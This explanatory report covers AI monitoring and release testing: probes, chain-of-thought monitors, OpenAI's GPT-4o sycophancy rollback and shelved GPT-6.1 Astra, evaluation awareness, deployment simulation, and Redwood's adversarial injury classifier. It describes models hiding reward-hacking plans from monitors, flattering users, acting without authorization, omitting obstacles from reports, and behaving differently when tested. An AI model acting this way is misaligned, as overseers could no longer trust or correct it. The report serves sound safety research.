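Prasad and colleagues looked for signs that the policy had learned to satisfy the probes in some unwanted way. It made about as many checkable claims per answer as the original model (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not simply become vaguer. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained policy's answer 50.9% of the time. Scores on ten standard benchmarks were nearly unchanged, with a two-point drop on one. Stronger selection didn't produce overoptimization either. When they used the reward probes to choose among up to 256 responses from the original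 model, a KL divergence of at most about 4.5 nats, the share that Gemini judged successful kept rising.

Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and judged the results. If it makes systematic mistakes about certain claims, the probes could learn those mistakes, and the final test would miss them. The researchers checked samples by hand, which reduces this concern. The monitoring probes missed 44% of the trained policy's hallucinations, and the policy improperly handled 42% of those they detected.

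### What would reconcile the two results

Prasad and colleagues credit the absence of evasion to the frozen probe and to the requirement that responses read naturally. Freezing alone can't explain the difference between the studies, because Cundy and Gleave's detector also used the original model's activations, and their policy still ended up lying in 93% of its answers.

The rewards for false statements are a more likely explanation. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, an undetected lie earned more than the truth, so a policy that told only the truth could always do better by finding the detector's mistakes. In the Goodfire experiment, a false correction earned about as much as a correct one if the probe classified both as correct. The policy could also earn reward honestly when it didn't have the right answer, by retracting the claim. Evading the probe would therefore have helped the policy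 only where evasion was easier than honesty.

The amount of optimization may matter too. Goodfire trained its policy for 360 steps and accepts that evasion might appear with more. Cundy and Gleave's GRPO runs used 150,000 episodes, but the studies differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison.

Researchers could separate these explanations by using one model and one detector and lowering the reward for an undetected lie from 2 to 1, the same as for a truthful answer. They would repeat this at several detector sensitivities and training lengths, and have people who hadn't supplied the detector's labels judge the answers. If policies stayed honest at the lower reward even with a weak detector, the extra reward for undetected lies would explain most of the difference. If they became deceptive in long runs, the Goodfire result would be due more to its short training.

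Until someone runs such a test, the Goodfire result supports using probes for behaviour that developers and labellers both want, such as accuracy. It is weaker evidence that probes work for deception that labellers reward when they fail to notice it, which many developers want a lie detector to catch.

### Penalties for "bad thoughts"

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is easier to monitor than its activations because people and other models can read it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only the model's actions and final answers. If a model writes that it plans to cheat on a test, a monitor may catch the plan even when the resulting code looks normal.

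Cundy and Gleave describe a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a policy during training for planning to reward hack, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. A monitor checked the policy's chain of thought and reduced the reward when the text showed such a plan. Under this penalty, the chain of thought stopped triggering the monitor, but the policy continued to reward hack. The researchers call this result obfuscated reward hacking.

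Penalising a plan in the chain of thought has a weakness that penalising a false answer doesn't. The plan can disappear from the text while the action stays the same and still earns its reward, but removing a lie changes the answer itself. If the text is easier to change than the behaviour, training favours changing the text. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment the detector influenced only the labels, whereas Baker and colleagues put the monitor directly into the reward, so its verdict affected every answer it checked.

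*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI organizations, recommends that developers consider how their training decisions affect the readability of reasoning, because that readability may be fragile. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) calls for developers to be able to show, before they continue with frontier AI, that training gave the model no incentive to undermine them and that they would detect reasoning about doing so. Penalizing reasoning makes both harder to show, because a clean chain of thought could then come from a well-behaved model or from one that has learned to evade the monitor.

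### Graders that saw the reasoning by accident

Keeping a model's reasoning out of its reward is difficult in practice. OpenAI scanned its past training runs and found that some automated graders had received the policy's chain of thought along with its answer. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that this affected 1.5% of training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. A similar mistake at Anthropic exposed the chain of thought in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

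These graders were not told to punish bad thoughts, but the reasoning might have influenced their scores anyway. OpenAI found no measurable effect on the rewards, and a general score for how well monitors can use the chain of thought stayed about the same during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the mistake and got a similar score.

The reviewer at Redwood, an AI safety research organization, concludes that this evidence removes about 80% of the concern the discovery had added. A large effect is now unlikely, but both measurements could miss a small, specific one. For example, the policy might have mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the graders might have lowered the reward only then. That would be about 15 in every million attempts overall (the review says 150, but 0.1% of 1.5% is 15 per million). The policy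 could have learned to leave out these statements without any visible change in the general score. The reviewer estimates a chance of about 3% that training suppressed such statements.

The comparison of rewards can't rule out an effect this small. Two graders that never see the reasoning but have slightly different instructions might disagree in 3% of cases, so a further 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning would be hard to notice. Even an effect of that size could matter in frontier training runs because they are so large. In a run of ten trillion tokens, 1% of the affected 1.5% is 1.5 billion tokens.

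OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately graded models' reasoning during training. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any released model. They didn't substantially change the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, which is good evidence about those properties. Rare statements about a model's goals could respond at a different rate, and the reviewer suggests testing them directly.

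### Reasoning as an alarm instead of a reward

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed initial guidelines for reinforcement learning on frontier models. One guideline, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to evade monitoring. The guidelines don't cover deployment, and OpenAI expects to revise them.

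OpenAI still monitors its models' reasoning. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system in which activation probes look for suspicious patterns, other models then review the reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can examine the complete record. A person reviews serious cases. When a model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured network in September, the system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

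An alarm of this kind doesn't lower the reward of the attempt that triggered it, so the policy gets no direct training signal to avoid triggering it. Some indirect selection remains if developers change or restart training until the alarms stop. But they can do this only a limited number of times, whereas a monitor in the reward affects every attempt it scores.

Even when graders can't see the chain of thought, it can still become less informative in other ways. The Redwood review points out that developers sometimes train new models on the outputs of older ones, which may pass on defects in the reasoning. Rewards for the final answer can also change the style of the reasoning before it. How much a model writes down may also depend on its circumstances. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* reports that OpenAI's model Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning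 when testers told it that someone was reading. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company therefore measures how well monitors can detect unsafe behaviour both during training and before deployment. As in the GPT-5.4 investigation, a stable average can hide the loss of a rare but important kind of statement.

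## Two OpenAI release decisions: GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra

Monitors and graders score one answer or one training attempt at a time, but a developer also has to decide whether to release the whole model. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that turned out to flatter users, and withdrew it within days. The new reward used in training and the main release test had both missed this problem. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of results from its own tests, which covered the behaviour that had got worse.

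### Five days in April 2025

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode, puts ChatGPT's audience at the time at 500 million people a week. A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the timeline:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began to roll out the update. It expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance.
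- **Friday 25 April:** The rollout was complete.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of watching early usage and feedback, OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage.
- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

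As well as complimenting users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI named mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour as safety concerns.

### Thumbs up and thumbs down as a reward

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once. They cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's written principles for model behaviour), and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects what the model learns.

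The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Training produces new answers that no user has rated, so the signal presumably came from a reward model trained on the ratings, though OpenAI's accounts do not explain this step. Such ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour an answer because it agrees with them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* similarly describes sycophantic models as ones that may exploit quirks in the people who judge them instead of giving better answers.

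According to OpenAI, the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The changes included better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a user asks about a risky business plan. A candid answer scores one point higher than a flattering one on the primary signal, but two points lower on signals that reward agreement. The total reward is a weighted average. If one change gives 20% of the weight to agreement, the candid answer still leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If a second change adds another 20%, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, so training now favours flattery even though the candid answer's lead on the primary signal hasn't changed. Testing either change alone would not have revealed the problem, because the candid answer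 would still have scored higher overall.

OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment. In its first, simpler account, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. That fits how ratings work, since a thumbs-up or thumbs-down records a user's reaction to an answer, not whether the advice turned out well. Neither account includes an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the share of the problem that came from the thumbs ratings is unknown. It's also unclear whether this was overoptimization in the strict sense, where a shorter training run would have avoided the harm, or whether the combined reward was higher for flattering answers from the start.

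### What the release checks measured

OpenAI ran four kinds of checks before the release.

| Check | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns from a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testing | How the model felt to experienced staff who knew the Model Spec | Some testers thought its behaviour was slightly off |
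| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |

None of these checks tracked sycophancy. The Model Spec already discouraged it, OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But OpenAI had not turned any of this into a release test. The evaluations that could block a release mostly covered users trying to do harm. OpenAI also evaluated deception and hallucination, but used those tests more to follow progress than to stop a launch. It had not yet focused on how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

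Another weakness of the A/B test was that it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the new reward was built on. A model that had learned to earn approval by flattering people would do well on both, so their agreement was weak evidence that the model had improved. Similarly, Gao and colleagues' gold model could not reveal mistakes it shared with the smaller reward models.

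The expert testers were the most independent check, and they felt that the update was slightly off. But they complained about tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to favourable numbers from users than to a vague objection from a few experts, and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision. Still, a developer who stopped every update that felt slightly off would also stop some good ones, and OpenAI has not published how often its testers' earlier doubts had proved unfounded.

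Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and promised to improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some releases and said it would give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. Its most general commitment was to treat problems with personality, deception, reliability and hallucination as possible reasons to block a release, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. A sycophancy test can catch a repeat of the April failure, but a new kind of failure will again have no dedicated test, so stopping the release will depend on whether someone acts on an impression.

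### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, in October 2026. The model was meant to do complex tasks with less human help. On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved the release, a decision first reported by The Wall Street Journal.

Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorization, or on how it tells users what work it has done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in tests the model sometimes carried on without asking for permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, or failed to disclose accurately what it had and had not done. Jain told the Journal that the model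 did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the Journal's report did not identify them, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

The model had also improved in one respect, as it was less prone to stopping before a task is finished, which OpenAI calls laziness. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. A missing password and a broken link can both keep an agent from finishing a task, so training that rewards finishing could teach it to get around both.

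The published accounts do not specify whether learned graders, simple programs or people scored the two evaluations. Learned graders are plausible because OpenAI has used them elsewhere to detect models that deceive users about their use of tools. The case is evidence that OpenAI tested for the behaviour that got worse and acted on the result, but it is not evidence that a learned classifier judged that behaviour correctly.

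Outsiders also can't check whether the decision was right. When a release gate wrongly accepts a model, users may find out within days, as they did with GPT-4o. If it wrongly rejects one, there is no public use to reveal the mistake. A developer who learns only from released models will therefore see more evidence that its gate is too loose than that it is too strict.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. The training pause followed from a 20 September incident involving a model other than GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had said it would investigate the regression and keep refining the underlying model, but the published accounts do not establish how much of GPT-6.1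 went into GPT-6.2.

The new model did not clearly fix the second fault. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. The release gate evidently does not require a new model to match the old one on every measure. Because OpenAI has not published rates for GPT-6.1, nobody outside the company can tell how much GPT-6.2 improved on it.

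### When the model recognizes the test

A release test is informative only if the model behaves in the test as it will with users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives several reasons why it may not. The tests may cover too few of the ways people use a model, their prompts are often deliberately difficult, and the model may recognize that it is being tested (known as evaluation awareness) and behave differently.

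Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Williams and colleagues later measured it in GPT-5.2 in several ways. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test. They also had monitors search GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how its work is overseen. The simulated deployment row refers to new answers GPT-5.2 wrote to real users' conversations.

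| Source of the transcripts | Identified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

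The first column shows only that GPT-5.2 can recognize tests when asked. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The other two columns are more relevant to a gate because they record what the model considered while it worked. Such thoughts were more often judged to affect its decisions in alignment tests than in simulated deployment. But these columns miss any awareness the model doesn't write down.

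The potential effect on a release gate is large. A hypothetical model might misbehave in 10% of the situations it classifies as real and in none it classifies as tests. If it recognized tests as reliably as GPT-5.2 recognized the scheming tests, it would fail an average of 0.1 times in 10,000 test runs but misbehave about 9.5% of the time in real conversations. A developer who retrained or discarded every model that failed would also select for models like this one, because a model that misbehaved as often in real conversations but couldn't recognize tests would fail them.

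No published result shows GPT-6 Astra to be such a model, but its tests are hard to interpret. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a new test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. But Mint reports that in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that the target relies on).

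One explanation is that GPT-6 Astra recognized OpenAI's test. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, raises the concern that the model might only pretend to be well behaved, and Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of its samples at high reasoning effort. Another explanation is that the two tests covered different situations, and training against the first kind of overreach did not carry over to the second. Under either explanation, a score of 0% on one test is weak evidence about the rate in other situations. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, so the problem has probably not shrunk since.

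### Predicted and observed rates of misbehaviour

Williams and colleagues tried to make the test resemble deployment by using real conversations. Their method, deployment simulation, works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Let the new model write the next answer.
3. Search these answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
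4. Use learned graders to count each known kind of misbehaviour. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare.

They applied this to four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The graders were GPT-5 models that looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and deceiving users about tool use. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates. These forecasts were blind but not strictly made in advance, because they included an improvement to the method made after the release. The studies of earlier models were retrospective.

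Across 60 comparisons from three releases, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. The method was best at predicting the direction of large changes. When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a collection of prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, was right in 7 of 13, about as often as chance. Difficult prompts can show how a model behaves in hard cases, but they are a poor guide to whether users will see that behavior more or less often.

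For GPT-5.4, simply assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's was about as accurate overall as the simulation, which came closer in only 11 of the 20 categories. The simulation did better on the larger changes, which a release gate needs to catch. It came closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only three of the other nine.

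The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 redo its answers in conversations from after its release. Most of the largest errors remained even with the same conversations, so they came from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how its tools behaved. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because a developer can fix a simulation more easily than predict what users will ask.

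The forecast can match the outcome even if the graders are wrong, because the same graders produced both numbers. If they miss a certain kind of deception, both numbers will be too low. For GPT-4o, the simulation would have included people asking for personal advice, which the offline evaluations may have lacked. But OpenAI would still have needed a grader for sycophancy, or an automatic search able to detect it. In a retrospective test, the search found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, where it first appeared, but this is only one example, and a fairly common one. The simulation also covers only one answer at a time, while OpenAI attributed part of its mistake to ignoring how users' interactions develop over time. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

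Rare behaviour can also go undetected. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 0.003% of answers, the lowest rate they expected to detect. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If each received only one answer a week, behaviour at that rate would occur about 15,000 times a week.

Outside researchers and auditors could get a rough warning of misbehavior from a weaker version of the method that doesn't require OpenAI's records. Williams and colleagues repeated the method with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 63.9% of cases, they were right about which of two models would misbehave more.

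The faults that held back GPT-6.1 Astra are harder to forecast because they arise when an agent uses tools. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with Codex. At first, a judge model shown a real and a simulated continuation side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one in only 11.6% of cases. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes forecasts of this kind for internal Codex use, so by September 2026 the company was applying the method to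 agents as well as to chat.

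## A filter meant never to pass a description of injury

In August 2021, Redwood Research started work on an output gate meant to fail far less often than about 0.003% of the time, the lowest rate of misbehaviour that OpenAI's deployment simulation could detect. The team wanted a classifier so reliable that nobody could find an input with a noticeable chance of producing a bad output. As a harmless, easily recognized stand-in for a catastrophe, they chose a sentence in a story where someone gets hurt.

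*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), by Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, reports that the filter made descriptions of injury about a thousand times rarer in ordinary stories. But people who looked for descriptions it would miss could still find one in under half an hour.

### Stories without injuries

The system combined two models. The generator, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model trained on fan fiction, read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one. The classifier, with 304 million parameters, estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury. If this probability was above the threshold, the system discarded the sentence and the generator wrote another. After 100 failed attempts, the system gave no output.

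A sentence counted as injurious if it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than the reader would have expected. The injury had to be at least as bad as a cut or a bruise, and illness and death also counted. Damage to robots and skeletons did not count, so the labellers had to ask whether injuries to vampires and the Terminator did.

More than 100 people labelled examples, though 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. The training set had 166,210 snippets, each a prompt and its continuation. The team picked stories with more violence than usual, so about 10% of the snippets described injury. Labellers could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and the team treated "unsure" as "yes" in training to make the classifier cautious.

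### Why a strict threshold cost so little

A filter that blocks everything never passes a description of injury, so Ziegler and colleagues also measured how much filtering lowered the quality of the stories. They showed raters a filtered and an unfiltered continuation of the same prompt and asked which was better. Quality was the share of comparisons that the filtered continuation won, with a tie counting as half a win, so a score of 50% means that filtering did not lower quality. If none of the generator's 100 attempts passed the filter, the filtered system lost that comparison.

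The researchers then looked for the strictest threshold that kept the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for quality above 48%. To avoid paying for new ratings at every threshold, they had raters compare pairs of unfiltered continuations once. For any threshold, they could then calculate how often the continuations that passed had won.

The resulting thresholds were between 0.17% and 0.21%, so the filter blocked a sentence if the classifier gave it more than about a one in 500 chance of describing an injury. The scores were poorly calibrated, so these were not the real probabilities. At these thresholds, the classifiers blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences. Roughly nine out of ten blocked sentences were harmless, because injuries were rare. In a direct test on 5,000 prompts, quality was still between 49.2% and 49.6%.

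These figures slightly understate the effect of blocking a sentence. Redwood Research pointed out in 2021 that when the unfiltered continuation would also have passed the filter, both continuations are random draws from the same set, so each is equally likely to win. The whole loss must therefore come from the quarter or so of cases in which the filter would have blocked the unfiltered continuation. An overall score of 49.4% implies that the filtered continuation won about 48% of those comparisons, give or take 2.5 points, so the loss is small even in those cases.

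In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Filan suggested that such a strict threshold does less damage in story writing because a story can continue in many equally good ways, whereas a player of the board game Go has to find one of a few strong moves. Ziegler agreed and expected more damage in tasks with less freedom. Raters also judged only one sentence at a time, and Ziegler thought a longer story written through the filter would probably become boring.

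The filter could also replace a blocked sentence with another one, which many commercial gates cannot do. If such a gate blocked a quarter of harmless requests, the users who sent them would get no answer.

### Counting failures that almost never happen

To measure reliability on ordinary inputs, the researchers collected 100,033 new snippets without favouring violent stories. Two people labelled each snippet, and a third settled disagreements. They found injuries in 2,447 snippets, so the unfiltered generator introduced one about 2.4% of the time.

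The table compares a baseline classifier with three others whose training data also included failures that people had deliberately searched for. Each of these three adds another kind of failure to the training data used in the row above.

| Training data | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | Injurious outputs after filtering | Harmless snippets blocked | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary snippets (baseline) | 2 | 0.0030% | 25.5% | 49.3% |
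| Plus failures written by hand | 3 | 0.0049% | 27.0% | 49.6% |
| Plus paraphrases of those failures | 2 | 0.0034% | 27.8% | 49.2% |
| Plus failures written with a software tool | 2 | 0.0022% | 24.5% | 49.4% |

The third column reflects the system's repeated sampling, so it can differ from the share of accepted test snippets that were injurious. Suppose that for a violent prompt, the classifier rejects 90% of continuations, passes 9% that are harmless, and passes 1% that are injurious. Because the system keeps drawing continuations until one passes, 10% of its outputs for this prompt are injurious.

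Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by giving some snippets more weight. For each accepted snippet, they generated 100 new continuations of the same prompt and calculated the share p that the classifier accepted. The snippet then received a weight of 1/p, and

failure rate = total weight of accepted injurious snippets / total weight of all accepted snippets.

This let them label one set of unfiltered snippets and use it for all four classifiers. Labelling filtered outputs directly would have been simpler, but each classifier would have needed its own set.

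The estimates are very uncertain because they depend on two or three missed injuries. The 95% confidence interval for the final classifier runs from 0 to 0.0056%. The true rate can't be zero, since the classifier missed two injuries. The interval includes zero because the researchers calculated it by repeatedly resampling the test prompts, and about 13% of resamples contain neither miss.

The upper end may also be too low. Weights could reach 100 for prompts where the filter rejects almost every continuation. The total weight was roughly 100,000, so one miss with a weight of 100 would have raised the baseline's estimated failure rate from 0.003% to about 0.1%. Ziegler and colleagues warn that their sample may by luck have contained no such high-weight misses.

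The differences between the classifiers in the table therefore mean little. At two misses per 100,000 snippets, a developer would have to label about a million snippets to see 20 misses. The researchers instead compared the classifiers at looser thresholds, where there were more errors to count, and again found no noticeable difference on ordinary stories.

Another limit is the accuracy of the labels. The two labellers disagreed about 0.39% of the test snippets, around 130 times the baseline's estimated failure rate. Together, the four classifiers missed four different snippets, and the researchers considered only one clearly injurious, because it mentions a character's death. In another, someone tells a character that he "didn't look so good" last time, which could mean he was hurt or drunk. More labels would narrow the statistical uncertainty, but measuring much lower failure rates would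 also have required a definition of injury with fewer borderline cases.

The test also covered a narrow range of stories. The team had trained the generator on the alphabetically first part of its archive, mostly stories about the teenage spy Alex Rider. Ziegler told Filan that the results might therefore apply mainly to particular kinds of injury.

### Finding failures and retraining

Random sampling finds so few failures at this level that it is also a poor source of training examples. Adversarial training has people or programs search for failures on purpose:

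1. Someone looks for an injurious snippet that the current classifier accepts.
2. Other people check that it really describes an injury.
3. The developer adds the snippet to the training data, with the correct label, and retrains the classifier.
4. The search starts again with the retrained classifier.

This resembles the on-policy labelling that worked for robots, but the new examples come from a deliberate search instead of from the policy's own behaviour.

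Contractors first wrote snippets by hand while watching the classifier's score. A language model then paraphrased the snippets that had fooled the classifier, and people checked the results. Finally, contractors rewrote snippets that described injury, using a tool that showed which words affected the score most and suggested replacements. These methods supplied 18,910 training snippets, about 11% of the total. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers removed the same number of ordinary snippets.

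Fully automatic attacks were less useful. A program can change a sentence until the classifier accepts it, but someone still has to check whether the sentence describes an injury. The researchers also tried to train a language model to write snippets on which two classifiers disagreed. It often wrote harmless snippets that one classifier wrongly blocked, and its snippets were too similar to one another.

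Redwood Research described a more general obstacle in 2021. If a developer has a method for recognizing snippets that the classifier probably gets wrong, the filter could use it to block them. Such a method can still be worth using in training if it is too slow or resource-intensive to run on every output. But once the filter includes everything the developer knows about its weaknesses, the developer has no easy way to predict where the remaining errors are.

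The researchers measured the effect of adversarial training by timing contractors as they looked for new failures. The table gives the average minutes per failure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Method of search | Baseline classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure, with or without the tool. The tool cancelled most of this gain, since finding a failure with the tool in the final classifier took only slightly longer than finding one without it in the baseline.

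The protection a doubling gives depends on how many people are searching. If 1,000 people each searched for one minute and found failures at the same rate as the contractors with the tool, they would find about 77 in the baseline and 38 in the final classifier, which is still far too many if one failure is a catastrophe.

After retraining, the final classifier blocked most of the examples that contractors had used to fool earlier versions. Most of the examples they found that fooled the final classifier also fooled earlier versions, so these weaknesses had probably been there from the start. Retraining didn't noticeably increase errors on ordinary stories.

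The remaining failures also seemed less serious. A researcher rated ten snippets per classifier without knowing which classifier each had fooled. The worst one for the baseline described a character who had lost a hand, while the worst for the final classifier only hinted that a character's father had died. This is weak evidence because it depends on one person's ratings of a few snippets and on what the contractors happened to look for.

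### What the team took back

In September 2022, Redwood Research wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the tone of its original announcement had been too positive, and that it regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had accomplished. Its measurements had not changed. The team had wanted a system with no known failures, but random sampling still found injuries that got past it, and adversarial training had not measurably reduced their rate.

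The final classifier still made glaring mistakes. After about 40 minutes with the tool, a researcher found a sentence in which a character dies instantly and violently, followed by an irrelevant list of military phrases. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough to pass the strict threshold. The contractors' milder examples had therefore not shown how bad the remaining failures could be.

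In another follow-up, the team applied a 50% threshold to snippets outside the training data that contractors had written with the tool. The classifier accepted more than 99% of them, although about two-thirds were injurious. At the strict threshold of 0.2%, it had blocked nearly all of the injurious ones. It had apparently learned to score such snippets slightly higher, enough to exceed the strict threshold, without learning to recognize the injuries. The team thinks its model was too small to learn much from roughly 6,000 human-written examples.

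Redwood Research gives several reasons for the disappointing result:

- **The training examples were too mild.** The team had told contractors to get the lowest possible score while keeping the snippet injurious, which rewarded ambiguous cases. The classifier therefore saw few examples of the worst failures.
- **The team retrained too rarely.** It updated the classifier only once while contractors were collecting failures with the tool, so they could keep using the same few tactics. More frequent updates would have forced them to find new ones.
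- **The classifier may have learned to spot the attack.** Snippets written with the tool had telltale signs. A classifier that becomes suspicious of those signs will do better on similar snippets without getting better at recognizing injuries in general.
- **The task was a poor model of the problem.** The classifier could fail simply because it didn't understand a sentence, and a larger model would make fewer such mistakes. The team was more worried about capable systems that cause harm deliberately.

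The team suspects that much of the measured improvement comes from the classifier recognizing the attack. The result at the 50% threshold fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because a classifier that had learned a little about injuries in general could also produce slightly higher scores. A better test would use equally difficult snippets written by other people with other methods.

Ziegler also told Filan in his interview that the team had counted borderline cases as injuries in both training and the final test, so the classifier had to get even the most ambiguous ones right. He wished they had trained it to block a wide set that included ambiguous cases, but tested it only on a narrower set of clear injuries. The ambiguous cases would then have served as a safety margin, in which small errors by the filter would do no harm.

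The team concludes only that developers shouldn't expect to achieve robustness easily on a difficult task while making many mistakes. It does not consider the project proof that adversarial training fails, because better choices might have produced a better result.

### Filtering the generator or training it

Redwood Research worried that running the generator and classifier repeatedly would be too slow, so the second step of its 2021 plan was to train the generator with reinforcement learning, probably using the classifier as the reward model. The trained generator would then write safe sentences on its first attempt.

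The team didn't take this step in the published project. Ziegler told Filan that they left the generator unchanged and drew new sentences until the classifier accepted one. This was practical because the classifiers rejected 50% to 60% of the generator's sentences, so each accepted sentence took 2 to 2.5 attempts on average.

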